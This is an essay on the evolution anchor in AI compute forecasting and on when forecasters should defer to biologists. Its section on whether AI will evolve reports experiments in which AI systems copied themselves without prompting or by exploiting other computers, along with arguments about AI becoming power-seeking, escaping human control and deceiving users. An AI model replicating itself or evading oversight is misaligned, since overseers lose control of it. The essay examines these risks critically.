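Natural selection produced brains, but when the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy reviewed attempts to evolve software, he found no case where selection had produced a non-trivial program from scratch without human help (*Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, 2018). He counts a program as non-trivial if an average programmer would need at least an hour to write it. One system he examined took 5,700 generations to evolve a program that printed "hi" followed by stray characters. A program that printed "I love all humans" took about six million generations.

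Yampolskiy considers several explanations, including poor simulated environments and too little computing power. He concludes that the space of working programs is very large and discrete, with no gradual path for selection to follow. He also argues that if software can't evolve even in principle, the accepted explanation for the origin of species must be wrong, because organisms are solutions to problems just as programs are. This doesn't follow, because deleting one bracket can stop a program from running, whereas many mutations leave an organism's traits unchanged, and those neutral changes give a population routes to new designs. The failures are evidence about the fitness landscape of computer code and a warning for anyone who plans to rerun evolution in a simplified code, but they don't show that biological evolution needed more than 10^41 FLOP.

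Programmers now evolve software by having language models propose the changes. A model that has learned from human code rarely makes errors such as a stray bracket, so most of the variants are worth testing. Even then, selection adds less than some published comparisons suggest. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) points out that researchers usually give each method the same number of proposals, but a proposal in an evolutionary search uses 4.6 to 7.2 times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) as asking the model for a fresh answer. When both methods use the same number of tokens, evolution's lead shrinks but doesn't vanish. The lead could grow in longer runs, because the fresh answers had stopped improving while evolution was still making progress.

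### What natural selection had to find for itself

Someone defending the 10^41 figure could object that all these comparisons unfairly favor gradient descent, because it adjusts the parameters of a network that people designed, using data that people chose. Natural selection also had to produce the neuron, the brain's layout, its learning rules and the body it controls, while other evolving species kept changing the surroundings.

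The experiments show that such choices matter. Salimans and colleagues found evolution strategies unreliable until they changed how their networks processed inputs. In some Atari games, random changes to a standard network had mostly produced players that took the same action whatever was on the screen. The researchers recognised the problem and fixed it, but a blind search would have had to find a better design by trial and error, and its compute total should include those trials.

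A fair comparison would therefore include the computation that researchers spent on finding good designs, but this would not close the gap. The largest data centre known to Epoch AI has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can perform roughly 10^15 FLOP/s. A hundred such centres running for ten years would perform about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, far more than everyone in AI research has used so far. The comparison should also include the researchers' own thinking, but even the brains of everyone who has ever lived add only about 10^35 FLOP.

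The objection is harder to answer for training data. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they inherit some of what evolution and culture took a very long time to produce. Their success doesn't show that gradient descent could have reached human abilities from nothing. This hardly matters for Cotra's forecast, because she was asking what engineers would need, and engineers have the text. But it means researchers can't use current AI to determine how much computation intelligence would require in a world without people to learn from.

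### How far training runs are from 10^41

The largest training run known to Epoch AI is Grok 4's, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At the rates Cotra assumes, the world's nematodes perform that much computation in 50 seconds. Cotra's evolution anchor is 200 trillion times larger than the Grok 4 run.

Developers often don't disclose how much computation they used to train newer models, including those that have settled open problems in mathematics, but hardware limits how much they could have used. The largest data centre, running at full speed for a year, could perform about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. That is 13 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor and only twice the median of Cotra's lifetime anchor, the lowest of her six anchors.

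The comparison needs correcting because Cotra's medians assume the methods of 2020, and a FLOP achieves more now than it did then. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. That is between Cotra's lifetime and short-horizon anchors, and still 12 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor.

Training computation for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a run would reach 10^41 FLOP about 20 years after Grok 4. Data centres are growing quickly. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month*, expects one Microsoft site to manage over 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027. But the fivefold trend can't last for 14 orders of magnitude on anything like present hardware. The largest data centre, with a power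 capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, would take about 4.5 trillion years to perform 10^41 FLOP and would use as much energy as the Earth receives from the sun in tens of thousands of years.

### What went wrong in the 2020 forecast

Six years later, the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and concluded that most of it had held up. Progress had come largely from more computation, as Cotra expected, and she had roughly predicted the growth in spending and the fall in the price of computing. But her median date, in the 2050s, no longer looked plausible.

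Alexander mainly blames Cotra's assumption that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year. The observed figure was about 200%. Over ten years, the lower rate multiplies efficiency by 14 and the higher one by 59,000. Cotra took her rate mostly from a single paper on image recognition, adjusted it downwards, and said she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and image recognition had become an easy one. Hobbhahn had also argued that Cotra's rate was too low, and raising it brought his forecast forward much more than his cut to the evolution anchor did.

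Alexander takes the observed rates from a 2025 assessment by John Crox, which used Epoch AI's data. Cotra's assumptions implied that effective computation, which combines hardware, spending and algorithms, would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold. Covering 12 orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at the first rate and 12 years at the second. When Crox put the observed rates into an updated version of Cotra's model, the model gave a date of 2030.

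The anchors made much less difference. Alexander reports that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor, a brain-sized network with feedback after hours to days, barely changes the date. This is because the median requirement already falls at that anchor. Cotra's weights, added up from the lowest anchor, total 35% before it and 65% once it is included. If a forecaster deletes the evolution anchor and scales up the other weights, those totals become 39% and 72%, so the median stays at the same anchor.

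In the review, Alexander gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, whereas Cotra's central figure is 10^41. For the same reason, an error of four orders of magnitude in this much-ridiculed number has almost no effect on the median date.

### A bound that is hard to refute and hard to use

Karnofsky uses the figure as an upper bound on the compute required, so the success of much smaller training runs can't be evidence against it. Only a failure at 10^41 FLOP could refute it, and nobody can run that test.

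The bound was useful in 2020, when the largest training runs used about 10^23 FLOP and a sceptic could reasonably say that no amount of computation would be enough. Evolution gave a reason to think that some finite amount would be. Forecasters now have better evidence because they can observe what models do as training computation grows. Alexander noted that AI could already do most tasks that take people seconds, was progressing through those that take hours, and was close to those that take a full day, a mark it has since passed. Each such result makes a requirement above 10^41 FLOP less likely, and this inference doesn't depend on any assumption about worms.

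The bound would matter again if current methods stopped improving well short of human abilities. A forecaster could then argue that a search as large as evolution's would still succeed. But the forecaster could use that argument to predict a date only if somebody could afford to run the search, and nobody could afford 10^41 FLOP without enormous gains in the efficiency of chips or algorithms.

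## When should a forecaster defer to an evolutionary biologist?

No evolutionary biologist appears to have published a criticism of the 10^41 figure. Ahuja and Schmidt list six direct critics (Lin, Sempere, Meandering Moose, Erdil, Yudkowsky and Hobbhahn), none of whom seems to be an evolutionary biologist. Pigliucci, a former evolutionary biologist, criticized Chalmers's version of the argument, which didn't include a number.

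Evolutionary biologists have written about AI, but on questions other than the compute estimate. Paul Rainey and Hochberg, for example, argue that humans and AI could one day function as a single evolutionary individual, as two microbes did when they merged to form the first complex cells (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*). The biological objections to the anchor mostly began as claims about evolution in general. Other people later applied some of these claims to the compute estimate, and no one has applied the rest.

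| Objection | Who made it about evolution | Who applied it to evolution's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Human intelligence took luck | Simpson, Mayr, Gould | Shulman and Bostrom, Erdil |
| Selection doesn't aim at intelligence | Most biologists since Darwin | Shulman and Bostrom, Cotra |
| Few of the animals counted were our ancestors | Follows from textbook population genetics | Almost nobody; one commenter on Sempere's post came close |
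| Selection stores little information | Haldane, Kimura | Shulman and Bostrom, who only suggested using such limits |
| The search could get stuck or take too long | Wright, Kauffman | Lin, who reached a similar point through computer science |
| Evolution isn't an algorithm | Kauffman, Jaeger | Nobody; they were writing about AI in general |
| Neurons need bodies and surroundings | No particular biologist | Lin, Sempere, Meandering Moose |

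A biologist's objection can have different implications when applied to AI forecasting. Gould was writing about undirected evolution on Earth, not an engineer's search. A forecaster can accept his view of how much evolution depended on accidents, but still has to work out how that affects a compute budget.

One of the criticisms on Ahuja and Schmidt's list has nothing to do with biology, so a biologist can't help a forecaster choose between Yudkowsky's and Lin's views on it. Yudkowsky argues that AI advances through breakthroughs in algorithms, which nobody can predict by extrapolating from today's methods. He expects breakthroughs to bring transformative AI much sooner and would discard the anchors. Lin also thinks a more efficient approach may be needed, but can imagine it taking far more than 30 years.

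### How an outsider can judge experts

Many people take Cotra's forecast on trust. When Clarke and McCaffary surveyed people about what they based their AI timelines on, her report was the second most cited source, after their own reasoning.

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He defines an expert as someone who has many more true beliefs about a subject than most people do, and the skill to answer new questions about it. Novices have no opinions of their own to check the experts against, so Goldman lists five other kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree, third parties' assessments (including qualifications), signs of bias, and track records.

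Arguments are less helpful than they might seem, because a novice can't check most of the premises. A forecaster who reads Carlisle's paper on the age of animals can't tell whether the team chose the right fossils. But outsiders can check some premises. For example, anyone who knows a little set theory can see that Kauffman and Roli misuse the axiom of extensionality.

Goldman adds that a novice who watches a debate can notice which expert answers every objection. This is a reasonable but inconclusive sign of expertise. Forecasters can't use it to judge the anchor, because they and biologists haven't debated the figure.

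Agreement between experts is weak evidence if they copied one another. Goldman compares this to a rumour, which doesn't become more credible when a fourth person repeats it. Cotra took her number of nematodes from a blog post. Sempere quoted it in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* and accepted the comparison she drew from it, adding that he hadn't looked at the literature. Ahuja and Schmidt then repeated the number, so all three documents depend on one amateur estimate. The soil census by van den Hoogen and colleagues is much better evidence because it doesn't depend on that estimate.

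### Questions that span several fields

Experts can also go wrong when they make judgments outside their own field. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2019) calls this epistemic trespassing. In *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf* (2018), Ballantyne and Dunning give the example of Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who promoted vitamin C for health benefits that medical experts denied.

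Trespassing is hard to avoid on questions that Ballantyne calls "hybridized", which take evidence and techniques from two or more fields to answer. *On “Epistemic Trespassing” and Intellectual Modesty* gives the example of moving America's electricity grids to renewable energy, which requires engineering, climatology and more. An engineer knows more about this than a layperson but still trespasses when judging the climatology.

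The evolution anchor is a hybridized question too. Zoologists know how many animals there are, neuroscientists know what a neuron does, computer scientists know how much computation a simulation takes, and philosophers study what we can infer from our own existence. Anyone who estimates evolution's total computation is therefore trespassing on someone else's field, and that alone can't be a reason to ignore them. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that trespassers with relevant skills and evidence must also know how and to whom to defer. By deferring they mean taking other people's opinions, and the shape of their debates, very seriously.

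This suggests that forecasters should split the estimate into smaller questions. When biological evidence can settle a question and biologists who worked independently largely agree, forecasters should adopt their answer. When the biologists disagree, the estimate should include the range of their answers. On questions about what a computer can do, forecasters should give a biologist's opinion no extra weight.

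| Question | Do the relevant experts agree? | What the forecaster should do |
|---|---|---|
| How many nematodes are there? | Roughly | Use the ecologists' count |
| Are living nematodes our ancestors? | Yes, they aren't | Stop calling them that |
| Does evolution aim at intelligence? | Nearly all say no | Accept it |
| Does selection maximise fitness? | No | Avoid arguments that depend on it |
| Would a second run produce human-level intelligence? | No | Use a wide range |
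| Must a blind search pay for its failures? | This is about algorithms, not biology | Judge the argument directly |

### Forecasters who judge biology

By this standard, Cotra did fairly well on the animal counts, since better data have roughly confirmed her figure. She was careless with the dates, giving the period as about 600 million years in one sentence and about a billion in another. Ahuja and Schmidt put the first neurons at 10^9 years ago and convert this to 10^16 seconds, which should be 3 × 10^16. A palaeontologist would probably have noticed, but the error is only half an order of magnitude.

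A biologist would have been more useful on the "average ancestor", since any evolutionary biologist could have told Cotra that our ancestors were far less numerous than the worms. But whether to count only our ancestors isn't a biological question, so a forecaster who wants an upper bound can accept everything the biologist says about ancestry and still keep the estimate of 10^41 FLOP.

In 2012, Shulman and Bostrom had already identified more of the relevant biology than Cotra's calculation uses. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, they list three ways to begin estimating the power of evolution's search: the generations and population sizes available to human evolution, mathematical models of evolutionary speed limits, and genetic measurements of past rates of change. Of these, Cotra uses only population sizes, and she takes them from worms rather than from our ancestors.

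Ahuja and Schmidt were more cautious than most. They did not quantify Lin's objection about the space of possible brains because, they wrote, they lacked the expertise.

### Biologists who judge algorithms

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman claim that no algorithm can be generally intelligent. Forecasters should take seriously what the three report about organisms, such as how often old body parts acquire new uses. Whether those facts limit what a computer program can ever do is a question for computer science and philosophy. Roli is a computer scientist, but many others in his field disagree that the facts about organisms show such a limit, so his qualifications don't settle the question.

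Combining the two fields hasn't yet produced an answer either. *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation* (2021) reports on a workshop of biologists and computer scientists who wanted to improve simulated evolution. Its organisers considered evolution a promising route to general intelligence because nobody would need to fully understand how to build it. But they warned that natural selection looks simple only if one ignores the biological and ecological setting in which it works. They also wrote that researchers don't sufficiently understand which features of biological evolution give it its advantages over simulated evolution. An engineer would need to know this before deciding what a rerun using less compute could leave out.

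### Whether AI systems will evolve

Biologists' knowledge bears more directly on whether AI systems will themselves evolve by natural selection. According to Richard Lewontin, co-author of the paper on spandrels, natural selection requires that individuals vary, that some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and that offspring resemble their parents. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that AI systems in a competitive market will meet all three conditions, and that selection will therefore make them selfish and power-seeking.

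The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but don't think Hendrycks's conclusion follows. Dog breeding also meets them, yet it has produced many meek and obedient dogs. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction. Companies decide which AI systems to copy or drop, so Boudry and Friederich call today's AI domesticated. They think domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since an army could breed it to kill. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become a grave danger if they "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision.

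Evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI researcher Luc Steels make nearly the same distinction in *Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS in April 2026. In their "breeder" scenarios, people decide what counts as fitness and control reproduction. In their "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises without human control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from their institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, notes that an evolving system needn't be clever to be dangerous. The rabies virus, for example, manipulates mammals without any intelligence.

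Boudry disagrees with the PNAS team, Müller and colleagues, about how close AI is to escaping human control. Farmers bred animals for traits such as the taste of their milk, which don't affect how easy the animals are to control. Müller and colleagues object that developers select AI for cognitive ability, which does affect how easy it is to control. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs have improved for decades without becoming harder to control. Müller and colleagues add that anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, which they think looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry answers that dogs and crops also came from thousands of separate breeders.

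The exchange continued in PNAS with *Reply to Boudry*, in which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite experiments where AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt, or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They accept that this isn't yet a result of evolution, but think it could lead to the ecosystem scenario. Both sides support restrictions on AI that replicates itself in the wild.

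A forecaster should defer to biologists on what uncontrolled selection tends to produce. Organisms evolve to evade whatever is killing them, as bacteria do with antibiotics, and neither side disputes this. Evolutionary biologists have no special authority on whether people still control the copying of AI, because that is a question about companies and software.

Müller and colleagues also appeal to authority. They find it alarming that their intuition matches that of Hendrycks, whom they describe as a leading AI safety expert. On Goldman's account, that agreement is strong evidence only if they and Hendrycks reached their views independently, but Müller and colleagues cite Hendrycks's paper in support of their argument. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose measurable thresholds for deciding when an AI deployment can evolve enough to need controls,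 which would give regulators a firmer basis than intuition.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that AI experts need help from biologists and psychologists to understand what it means for a system to have goals. In biology, deception benefits the deceiver's survival or reproduction. He argues that a language model has no such stake, so it only appears to deceive. Biologists are the right people to ask about that definition. But Boudry concedes that the appearance of deception can be worrying enough. AI researchers have to test how often a model misleads its users.

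None of this helps to estimate how much computation training takes, because a system that copies itself has already been trained. Müller and colleagues expect AI to evolve faster than organisms, because it could inherit what earlier versions learned and improve itself by design. That doesn't imply that an evolutionary search needs far less than 10^41 FLOP, since a fast search can still use an enormous amount of computation if it runs on enough machines. The systems they have in mind would also start from models trained on human writing rather than from anything like a worm.

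### When biologists disagree

Forecasters can defer to biologists only on questions where biologists have reached some agreement. Gould and Conway Morris, both eminent palaeontologists, reached nearly opposite conclusions about what would happen if evolution were replayed. Szathmáry helped develop the theory that evolution learns, while Kauffman denies that it is an algorithm at all. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) also lists the direction of evolution and the value of intelligence as an adaptation as continuing debates. A forecaster can find a distinguished biologist to support either side of most of these disputes, so quoting one proves little.

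Goldman's distinction between primary and secondary questions suggests a better way to use biologists' knowledge. Primary questions are the ones a field is trying to answer, such as how likely intelligence was to evolve. Secondary questions concern the existing evidence and how leading researchers interpret it. A biologist who can't answer the primary question can still tell a forecaster which findings both camps accept, how opinion is divided, and what evidence would change people's minds.

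A survey of many biologists would be more informative than the opinion of one famous biologist, provided the forecaster checked that those surveyed hadn't all taken their views from the same few teachers. The forecaster would have to ask questions that biologists can answer, such as how likely it is that animals with simple nervous systems would again give rise to something as clever as a crow, or that a crow-like animal would give rise to something like a human. Estimating how many FLOP either step would take is outside their expertise.
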